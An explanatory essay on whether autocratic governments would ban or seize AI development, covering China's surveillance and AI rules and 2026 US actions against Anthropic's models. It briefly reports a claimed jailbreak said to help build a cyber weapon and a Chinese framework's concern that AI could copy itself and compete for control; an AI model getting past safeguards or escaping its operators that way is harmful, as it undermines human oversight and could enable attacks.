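# Whether an authoritarian clampdown on AI development is plausible, and what would make it hard to enforce

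## What would an authoritarian clampdown on AI be?

An authoritarian clampdown on artificial intelligence (AI) is the coercive restriction of AI development by a government that courts, legislatures or voters cannot effectively check. People mostly raise the idea as a prediction or a fear that, as AI systems grow more powerful, a fascist or otherwise autocratic government might suppress them by shutting laboratories, seizing chips and jailing researchers. Sceptics answer that governments want the technology too much to suppress it, that researchers would leave, and that a country stopping alone would give its rivals an advantage. People on both sides often fail to distinguish between a government banning AI, taking it over, and regulating it by law.

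### Autocracy and fascism

*Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) sorts almost every country since 1900 into four types, and separates democracies from autocracies by whether rulers are in practice accountable to citizens through periodic elections. To count as a democracy, a country must pass one cut-off for multiparty competition and another for the fairness of its elections, and score above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 index of the freedoms that make elections meaningful, such as expression and association. Autocracies are either closed or electoral. In a closed autocracy, as Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2026) explains, citizens have no right to choose the chief executive or the legislature through multiparty elections. In an electoral autocracy, they vote for both but lack the freedoms that would make the vote free and fair.

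Lührmann and her co-authors also distinguish liberal democracies, where courts and a legislature can restrain the executive between elections, from merely electoral ones, where they may not. A fairly elected government that faces weak courts can issue an order against AI developers that stands until the next vote. China, a one-party state, is a closed autocracy under their definition, and its citizens cannot vote out the people who write its AI rules.

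Fascism is one historical kind of autocracy, and a harder one to define. In *The Five Stages of Fascism*, the historian Robert Paxton (1998) observed that everyone recognises images of fascism, such as the demagogue and the uniformed marchers, but that its boundaries blur when someone asks whether they include Stalin. His later book, *The Anatomy of Fascism* (2004), offers a working definition, reproduced in Goodreads' *The Anatomy of Fascism Quotes*. It describes fascism as a form of political behaviour centred on an obsession with national decline and victimhood. A mass party of nationalist militants, working uneasily with traditional elites, abandons democratic liberties and uses violence without legal or ethical restraint, for goals that include "internal cleansing".

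Fascists' collaboration with elites is most relevant to a large industry. *Touchstone Texts* (Hause, 2020), a review of Paxton's book, recounts how twenty-five leading industrialists met Hitler soon after he became chancellor and pledged the equivalent of tens of millions of today's dollars. It also recounts how, in June 1934, Hitler ordered the murder of General von Schleicher, one of the conservatives who had helped him into office. On that record, there is no particular reason to expect a fascist government to be hostile to a useful industry, though its leaders would have little reason to feel safe.

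People arguing about AI use "fascism" more loosely. Some mean a government that would suppress AI, while others associate the word with the technology itself. Coeckelbergh's *Technofascism* (2026) finds in digital technologies, including AI, forms of control and organisation that resemble historical fascism. OSnews' *AI as a fascist artifact* endorses an essay that calls AI a fascist project. "Autocracy" is the more useful term for discussing a clampdown, since what matters is whether anyone can remove or overrule the people ordering it. A junta or a personal dictatorship could order one without a fascist movement behind it.

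### Banning AI, taking it over, regulating it

The cases differ in what the order forbids, whether the state exempts itself, and who can overturn the decision. The examples in the table are invented.

| Example | What does it forbid? | Does the state exempt itself? | Who can overturn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibition.** A ruling council decrees that nobody may train a model above a set amount of computing power. Police close every large data centre, the army's included. | Training large models, by anyone | No | Only the council |
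| **State capture.** A president who has cancelled elections orders private laboratories to stop. Soldiers move their chips, models and staff into a defence institute, which carries on the work. | Private development | Yes | Only the president |
| **Lawful regulation.** A parliament requires a licence for large training runs. The regulator refuses one, and the company appeals. | Large training runs without a licence | Possibly in part, for instance for the military | Courts, parliament, and voters at the next election |

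In the first week, the council's ban and the president's takeover would look much the same from outside, with dark offices and guards at the data centres. Outsiders could tell which had happened only by whether work resumed at the defence institute. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* sketches a takeover in the United States, in which the government and a few partner countries use nationalisation and regulation to gain a monopoly over computing resources, data centres, algorithms and talent, much as the government once ran the Manhattan Project. Other governments then start their own programmes because they fear being left behind. Whether that scenario amounts to state capture depends on who could reverse it. If Congress passed the law, judges could review it and a later Congress could repeal it, the result would be lawful nationalisation rather than a clampdown.

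Severity does not make a measure authoritarian, since an elected legislature could forbid everything that the ruling council forbids. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues for a ban on AI research that could lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), compares it with existing bans on chemical weapons, and denies that outlawing one more technology would plunge the world into totalitarianism. Such a ban would still be lawful regulation as long as courts and voters kept the power to undo it. By contrast, a licensing rule in a closed autocracy may match a democratic one word for word and still leave a refused company with no real appeal. Under such a government the last column of the table never changes, so only the scope of the rule and whether the state exempts itself help to tell one measure from another.

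### How companies make frontier AI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Developers make one in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips wired together so that many thousands can work on a single calculation. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjust the weights to reduce the error slightly. They repeat this across trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and completed tasks, and the finished weights are saved as a file.

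Running the finished file is called inference, and it costs far less per use than training did. A common rule of thumb shows by how much. If *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each fragment of text and *D* is the number of fragments in the training data, then

- training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations;
- producing one new fragment afterwards takes roughly 2 × *N*.

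Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating each fragment of output takes about 2 × 10¹¹, so the training run uses as much computing power, or "compute", as writing 30 trillion fragments. Companies with hundreds of millions of users do generate output on that scale, which is why inference, the running of trained models, fills data centres too. The gap matters to a government trying to stop AI because training needs a large installation for weeks or months, while one copy of the weights runs on a much smaller set of chips. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on such a set, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, as "open-weight" models. No government can recall every copy.

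Few organisations can afford to train at the frontier. *If Anyone Builds It* stresses the extraordinary number of specialised chips involved and the electricity they draw, which make compute a natural target for control. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or in China, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. A clampdown on frontier development therefore depends mainly on the American and Chinese governments. An autocrat elsewhere could stop people from using AI, or harass those who adapt open-weight models, but would find little frontier training to shut down.

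### Where the worry comes from

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis gave the bloodiest version of the forecast in *The Artilect War* (2008). He predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than humans. He called those in favour Cosmists and those against Terrans. A third group, the Cyborgs, would want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. The Terrans would fear extermination by the machines, and would know they had to act before artilects existed, because afterwards it would be too late to resist. After a period in which executives were assassinated and robot factories burnt, the Terrans would seize power in a coup and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists would have expected this and would fight back, and the war would kill billions.

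The evidence for this is thin. De Garis estimated the death toll by extrapolating from the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars. He based the even split in opinion on the preferences of audiences at his own talks, which divided between 60/40 and 40/60. He also predicted handheld devices storing one bit per atom by about 2020, and no such device exists.

Its political reasoning is sounder than its numbers, partly because it also explains what would work against a clampdown. De Garis expected artificial brains to become the world's largest industry, with an economic momentum that would be very hard to stop. He expected the military momentum to be even greater, since neither the American nor the Chinese defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead. His Terrans avoid the problem of rival countries only because he assumes that a global government will exist by mid-century, so one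 coup would give them control of the whole world. Without a global government, they would control only one country, and the others would still be building artificial brains.

Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species, and he called for "relinquishment", the abandonment of whole fields of research. Ray Kurzweil (2000), an inventor and well-known optimist about technology, agreed in *Promise + Peril* that the dangers were real but opposed relinquishment. He wrote that giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide" for companies and nations, and that it would push the work underground, leaving the deadliest expertise to the least responsible people. He was willing to give up some narrow technologies, such as machines able to replicate themselves in the wild.

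By 2005 Kurzweil had added the political claim that only a worldwide totalitarian system could relinquish technology on a broad scale, and that even this would probably fail, because underground work would continue and favour destructive uses. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, similarly claims that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and still fail to achieve its aim, but defers the argument. A recent version of the claim is that a lasting worldwide ban on AI progress would need a global police state.

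Kurzweil thought a totalitarian outcome unlikely because he believed decentralised communication spreads democracy. His example was the Soviet coup of 1991, whose failure he credited to a clandestine network of fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers. That argument looks weaker now that China's one-party government has kept power through two decades of mass internet use. His point about how much force a halt would take also depends on what the state wants to halt. He was writing about fields in which the danger came from the combined results of many separate projects, most of them small and harmless in themselves. Frontier training in the 2020s needs a few very large sites, and closing those would intrude less on ordinary life than policing every laboratory.

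### The sceptical argument

These older disputes supply most of the case against expecting a clampdown today. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Governments want AI, for economic growth and for military power.
2. Researchers and companies want to continue, and they can move to countries that will let them.
3. Rival states will not stop, so a state that stops alone falls behind.
4. Enforcement leaks: people copy files and work in secret, and better methods reduce the compute that a given capability needs.

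So a clampdown is unlikely, or, if one happens, short-lived.

The R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank, calls bans and pauses futile because many nations would never agree to forgo AI while their adversaries advance. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the concern that research would move to places with fewer regulations and that better algorithms would eventually allow human-level AI to run on a personal computer. It argues that this is unlikely because restrictions on other technologies have not had these effects.

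The premises bear on different questions. Premise 1, about what governments want, bears on whether anyone attempts a clampdown. It counts much more heavily against prohibition than against state capture, because a ruler who badly wants AI has a reason not to ban it and an equally good reason to seize it.

Leaky enforcement (premise 4) affects whether a clampdown holds. It can prevent the attempt only if the ruler foresees the leaks, and governments do start policies that fail. Rivalry (premise 3) may deter a ruler who fears falling behind from attempting a clampdown, and may also force a ruler who has fallen behind to reverse one.

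The movement of researchers (premise 2) mostly affects whether a clampdown holds, and the effect depends on the ruler's aim. If a government only wants AI work to end on its own territory, emigration helps achieve that. A government that wants to own the technology loses the people it needs when they emigrate, which gives it a motive to close the border to them. Researchers who continue their work abroad completely defeat a prohibition only if the ruler wanted AI stopped everywhere.

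The two halves of the conclusion that a clampdown would be "unlikely or short-lived" need separate support. Whether one is unlikely depends on what a handful of people in power believe about AI and their rivals, and they may be mistaken. How long it would last depends on how quickly leaks and foreign competition start to hurt. A ban that collapsed after five years would be brief by the standards of political history, but several generations of frontier models would have appeared and been replaced in that time.

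## Would an autocracy rather stop AI or own it?

### What an autocrat gains

Every government has reasons to want AI, such as economic growth and better weapons. Autocrats, who don't face fair elections, also want protection from being overthrown by crowds or their own officers. AI helps them control crowds. Face-recognition software compares images from street cameras with identity photographs, so police can learn who attended a protest without sending anyone to watch it. Filters delete forbidden posts faster than human censors can read them. Both do work that would otherwise take many informers and patrol officers, any of whom might come to sympathise with the protesters.

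The most careful measurement of how well this works comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether unrest leads local police to buy face recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether the contracts help or hinder the firms that win them. They drew on 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, recorded by the GDELT project, which codes events from the world's press. From almost three million government contracts, they identified 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from face-recognition firms. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. They used China's compulsory software registrations to track what each of 7,837 firms had released and when.

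To see whether unrest leads to purchases, they compared each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) with itself over time:

*AI*(*i*, *t*+1) = *β* × *Unrest*(*i*, *t*) + *α*(*t*) + *γ*(*i*) + controls + error

Here *AI* is the amount of face-recognition software that police in prefecture *i* bought in the quarter after the unrest. The term *γ* accounts for permanent differences between prefectures, and *α* for anything that affected the whole country in that quarter. The estimate of *β* was about 0.20, so a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest increased purchases by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A booming city might have both more protests and more police spending, so the economists also used the weather. Thunder or rain affects how many people turn out when protests are breaking out elsewhere in the country, but has no obvious direct effect on the next quarter's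 police contracts. When they counted only the unrest that weather predicted, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. Police also bought more cameras after unrest. A year after buying the software, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits took desk jobs.

It is harder to establish whether the software then reduces unrest, since police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues compared how strongly protest-friendly weather increased protests in places with more and less police AI. One additional standard deviation of police AI weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Software and cameras together weakened it by at least half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies did not weaken it either, which counts against the idea that well-run local governments both buy more technology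 and have fewer protests. However, the estimate for software alone is imprecise, and with some sets of controls it is significant only at the 10% level.

The firms that sold to the police also gained. In the two years after its first police contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. In five of six versions of the estimate, police contracts raised output significantly more than contracts from other public bodies in places with similar unrest. Firms with police contracts were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. The economists suggest that access to government data explains part of these gains, because a firm can use what it learns from police footage in products for shops.

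They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression. They studied one technology, and could not tell whether it drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI. Counting software releases also captures new products better than it captures scientific advances.

In these contracts the Chinese police were customers for AI, and neither stopped it nor owned it. Economists have long expected autocracy to stifle innovation, partly because people won't invest heavily in a business that the ruler may seize. Steady government purchases can ease that problem, since a ruler who depends on a firm's next product has a reason not to seize its property. A state takeover would bring the problem back, and a ruler has little to gain from one while private firms sell what the state needs and follow its orders.

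### False alarms and missed threats

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), is the most direct challenge to the idea that AI entrenches autocrats. They accept that AI can confirm the identity of someone already on file. Moscow police, for instance, used metro cameras to find Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. But they doubt it can pick out future dissidents from a whole population, because dissidents are rare.

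In Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, police scan a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with software that is right 99% of the time. The software will probably flag all ten, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is therefore a threat. If the police require stronger evidence before the software flags anyone, they harass fewer innocent people but miss some of the ten. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better technology cannot remove it.

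The arithmetic doesn't support so strong a claim. Software that wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms in the same example, few enough for police to check by hand. The other reasons given are harder to overcome with better software. People who know what the software looks for change their behaviour, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so data about past dissidents become a poor guide to new ones. Local officials also distort the data, hiding or inflating incidents depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance.

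China's pandemic health codes are Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and red could mean confinement at home. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to keep them from travelling to a protest. That was deliberate abuse rather than a statistical error, but it showed people how arbitrary the system could be. Protests against the pandemic controls spread to several cities that November, and the government dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December. Three years of lockdowns probably did more to cause the protests than the app did. Iran uses street cameras to detect women without headscarves, but the cameras did not stop women from going without them or prevent the nationwide uprising of January 2026. The government survived by shooting protesters, and Anastasopoulos and Lian put the possible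 death toll above 30,000.

These failures are compatible with the Chinese results. Beraja and colleagues measured the average effect on local unrest and excluded the few events on a national scale. Software may well usefully reduce ordinary local protests and still fail in the rare national crisis that a ruler fears most. A ruler whose software fails in such a crisis has reason to keep more riot police but little reason to ban the software, because even a mediocre system helps to find known opponents and deters people who believe it sees everything.

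### What an autocrat fears

AI can also threaten a ruler. A chatbot, unlike a face recognition system, can answer a citizen's private question about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, and its developers cannot check every answer in advance. AI companies may grow rich, hold detailed data about the population, and have founders with their own public following. AI could also cause mass unemployment, which is dangerous for a government that people can remove only by revolt. In 2023, before AI had much effect on unemployment, China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate for several months after it passed 21%, which suggests the subject was already sensitive.

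Officials also worry about systems that nobody controls. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee published in 2024, includes the risk that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

Most of these fears give a ruler a reason to own AI rather than stop it. A state that owns the leading AI company does not have to worry about the company's independence, and can train its chatbot to avoid forbidden subjects, though imperfectly. It can keep AI out of occupations where layoffs would cause unrest while using it in the police and the army. Ownership does not address the fear of losing control of AI, because a system that escaped its operators would be equally dangerous whether it came from a state laboratory or a private one.

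### How China has acted on these fears

The government's fear of independent companies was most visible between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Within days they halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months. Beraja and colleagues describe this as a detention, though the government never announced one. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position and ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi days after it sold shares in New York.

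The campaign restricted online lending, exclusive deals with merchants, and foreign listings by companies that held sensitive data. It did not restrict AI research, and the five-year plan that the legislature approved in March 2021, in the middle of the campaign, listed AI first among the frontier technologies to develop. It is hard to tell whether the campaign slowed AI development anyway. Technology companies lost much of their market value and cut staff, which probably hurt their AI research, but pandemic lockdowns were hurting the economy in the same period, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The government subdued Alibaba but did not close it. The company released its first Qwen language models in 2023, and in February 2025 Ma was in the audience when Xi Jinping, China's leader, met the heads of private companies.

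China's rules on AI services are driven by fear of uncontrolled information. Since March 2022, providers whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to register the algorithms and carry out a security assessment, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. They apply to any content-generating technology offered to the public in China, even from abroad, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and they regulate training data as well as output.

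In practice, a company needs the internet regulator's approval before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. Officials did relax their first draft of the rules, which required generated content to be true and accurate, something no language model can guarantee. The final version required effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted models that a company does not offer to the public. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services. Approval delays launches and censorship takes engineering effort, but the rules do not limit the size of the models that companies may train.

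The newest rules took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality to maintain an emotional relationship with the user, such as AI companions. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, shows that the rules combine political control with user protection. Article 8 forbids output that incites people to subvert the state, output that encourages suicide, and flattery that makes users emotionally dependent. Article 11 requires training data to conform to "socialist core values", and Article 14 forbids virtual partners for minors. Providers must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and send the report to the regulator.

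Companies reacted before the deadline. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing user-created agents from their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) notes that Tencent's Yuanbao also suspended its agent features. The Straits Times' *‘Like my lover’* describes users saving their chat histories and grieving for companions they had had for two years.

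The companies went further than the text required by suspending these features altogether, since adults in China may still use AI companions. They were probably more worried about regulators, who can summon a company's head and order it to stop a service, than about fines, which are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). A firm the size of ByteDance has far more to lose from a hostile regulator than from one missing feature. Companies have no effective way to appeal this informal pressure, so the written rules are an incomplete guide to what they will dare to do.

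The same rules also promote the industry. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that the state supports home-grown algorithms and chips, and encourages companies to offer human-like AI for childcare and for keeping elderly people company. In 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster development of companion applications, according to the legal scholars 董 and 汪 in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026). Work assistants and scientific research fall outside the rules, and Latham & Watkins think internal use probably does too. The withdrawals have clearly set back companion products, part of a "digital human" industry that grew by 85% in 2024 to about 4.1 billion yuan. Less than three months of data is too little to show any effect on the development of the underlying models, and nothing in the rules is meant to affect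 it.

Chinese officials promote AI while restricting what it may tell citizens and how independent its developers may be. They even limit some AI researchers' foreign travel, which would make little sense if they wanted the research to end. But China has an unusually strong AI industry and an unusually capable bureaucracy. An autocracy without these might find a crude ban easier than detailed supervision.

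### Would fascists be different?

The historian Jeffrey Herf, in *Reactionary Modernism* (1984), studied German nationalists between the end of the First World War and 1945, including writers such as Ernst Jünger and Oswald Spengler and engineers who wrote for their professional journals. Many of these men embraced modern industry, though they despised parliamentary democracy and the Enlightenment. This is nearly the opposite of what people who predict a fascist clampdown may have in mind, which is not a communist government like China's but a movement devoted to blood and tradition that turns against technology.

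They managed this by changing what technology stood for. German conservatives often contrasted *Kultur*, the inner life of a people, with *Zivilisation*, the soulless commerce they associated with Britain, France and America. Herf's subjects moved technology from *Zivilisation* to *Kultur*. They treated the machine as an expression of will and beauty, and blamed the miseries of industrial society on trade and finance, which many of them identified with Jews. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, praised a "steely romanticism" suited to the age. Some leading Nazis, such as the agriculture minister Richard Walther Darré, favored peasant farming over industry, but rearmament took priority over their plans.

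A fascist government could denounce today's AI companies as greedy and foreign to the nation, seize them, and present the same data centres as a national achievement. Its supporters could remain hostile to Silicon Valley, because the government would use that hostility to justify the takeover.

The comparison is weaker where AI differs from the machines Jünger admired. A tank carries out its commander's decisions, but an AI system may replace the commander's judgement, which is awkward for a movement that attributes special insight to its leader. Language models also learn from text written all over the world, so unlike engines, they can express the liberal ideas that fascists want to eradicate.

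Herf's evidence also concerns ideas more than decisions. It shows that fascists could reconcile their politics with modern technology, but the Nazi government might have built tanks and rockets even without that philosophy, because it was preparing for war. This limitation matters little for a forecast about AI, since a fascist government today would also have military rivals.

More seriously, enthusiasm for technology did not protect the people who made it. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists, and some of its supporters attacked relativity as "Jewish physics". When the German army began to investigate nuclear fission in 1939, many of the physicists who could have helped were already abroad. A fascist government could damage its AI industry in the same way, slowing development without deciding to, if it persecuted researchers for their origins or politics while demanding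 results from those who remained.

### When would a ruler choose prohibition?

A ruler who sees AI as useful and controllable will prefer to own it, or to buy it from obedient companies. Prohibition becomes the better choice only under narrower conditions, and a ruler would probably need more than one of them:

- The ruler believes that advanced AI would escape control even in a state laboratory.
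- The ruler trusts nobody to run it. A general or security chief in charge of a powerful system might use it in a coup, and dictators already divide their armed forces among rival commanders for fear of one.
- Going without AI seems safe, because rivals have stopped too or a stronger ally provides protection.
- The ruler thinks that the technology is worthless or rests on false science.

A ruler who fears losing control or being overthrown in a coup has a motive to stop AI development, but may decide that abstaining is even more dangerous if rivals are expected to continue. A ruler who distrusts subordinates can also split the work between competing agencies, which gives up less than a ban but slows development somewhat.

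An autocracy would show that it preferred stopping AI to owning it if it banned all AI development, including its own. None of the Chinese measures comes close to that. Neither does China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining, which stopped private miners while the central bank developed its own digital currency. The Soviet Union's treatment of other sciences offers mixed precedents.

In August 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's support, declared at a meeting of the agricultural academy that genetics was a bourgeois falsehood. Officials closed laboratories and dismissed geneticists, and universities stopped teaching the subject. Because the state ran all these institutions, the ban was nearly total, and genetics did not fully recover until Lysenko lost his influence in the mid-1960s. Soviet leaders could sustain the ban because they believed the science was false, and because falling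 behind in it hurt them slowly, through poorer crops and medicine. A ruler today would find it harder to believe that AI does not work, because police and soldiers already use it.

Soviet cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, is closer to AI and had a different fate. In the early 1950s, newspapers and a philosophical dictionary denounced it as a reactionary pseudoscience. In the same years, Soviet engineers built their first electronic computers and used them for calculations on nuclear weapons and missiles. The attacks faded after Stalin's death in 1953, and by 1961 the Communist Party's official programme called for wide use of cybernetics in the economy.

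## What have elected governments already done to AI developers?

Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States, so its government's conduct is the best evidence of how a democracy behaves when it wants control over frontier AI. In 2026 President Donald Trump's administration forced one company's newest models offline, tried to cut the same company off from military contractors, asked another company to limit a launch, and discussed taking shares in AI firms. It relied on existing statutes, executive orders and private pressure rather than new laws.

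### The June export order

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released two versions of its most capable system on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks, because it considered models of this class unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the public.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. They were down by midnight, according to the R Street Institute. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

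Lutnick gave no specific reason in the letter, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, offered one afterwards, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Sacks claimed the jailbreak could help someone produce a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused.

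Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much less alarming jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and repair it. According to the statement, the model found a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier company could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set by statute.

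Outsiders have little evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was. But if Sacks was right, the government had reason to examine other models with similar abilities just as closely, and Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to restrict them.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, Tech Policy Press reports. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* gives the terms from his letter. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". The promise about future models may matter more than the shutdown,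 because it gave officials a say in products that did not yet exist.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs an export licence. Exporters normally learn what needs a licence from published regulations. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The rules also apply inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Rozenshtein writes that before June, nobody had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

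Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and its legal basis looked odd. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But Commerce identified no military-intelligence use, and it restricted every foreigner except lawful residents of the United States.

Using a model may not even count as an export, because the customer sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a "release" of its technology, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.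 If only sharing the weights counts as an export, the order could lawfully apply to Anthropic's foreign employees but not its foreign customers.

Commerce could reply that customers get more than answers, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own on the replies. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the running version, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the running version as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, that an answer could itself be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. But Commerce's letter named the two models and did not single out any dangerous kind of answer.

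Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The withdrawal a week later left the order's legality unsettled. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Another company that received such a letter would find it hard to fight quickly, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual procedures for challenging a government agency. It could still argue that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute.

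### What one letter could stop

The order took effect so quickly because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and customers had no copies, so the company could cut them all off at once. It also had strong reasons to obey. Wilfully breaking export law is punishable by up to twenty years in prison, and Anthropic had filed papers for a stock-market listing on 1 June.

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because inspectors can trace crates of chips by serial number but cannot trace software that way. This is true of weights that people have already downloaded, but for a hosted model, the developer is the chokepoint. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the same letter would have had almost no effect on copies already made.

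The government also got a wider shutdown than it had ordered. Commerce demanded that Anthropic separate foreigners from Americans, and the company could comply in time only by cutting off everyone. Similarly, in China, companies facing the rules on AI companions withdrew features that the rules allowed. Officials can issue a fairly narrow order and rely on companies to restrict more than it requires, for fear of breaking it.

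The order did not prohibit training. Anthropic kept its chips and weights, and staff who were citizens or permanent residents could keep working with both models. Foreign staff lost access for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that this kind of restriction could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and that a lasting one would make it very difficult to recruit abroad. Even under a lasting restriction, Anthropic could have kept training new models, though more slowly. To halt that work, officials would have needed a different order and a way to check that the company obeyed, because a training run, unlike a chatbot going offline, is invisible to anyone outside the company and its data centre.

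### The Pentagon's "supply-chain risk"

Anthropic's dispute with the military began earlier. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies, including Anthropic, whose models were already in use on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of what followed on a court opinion. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. The company refused two days later.

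On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. This last threat was much more dangerous than the others. Anthropic could survive without the Pentagon as a customer, but it depends on Amazon's data centres, and Amazon is a military contractor. If fully enforced, the ban could have cut Anthropic off from the computers on which it trains and runs its models.

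Hegseth issued the formal designations on 3 March under two separate statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March. She struck it down on 27 August, along with the ban on contractors' other dealings with the company. She called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a company that criticised them.

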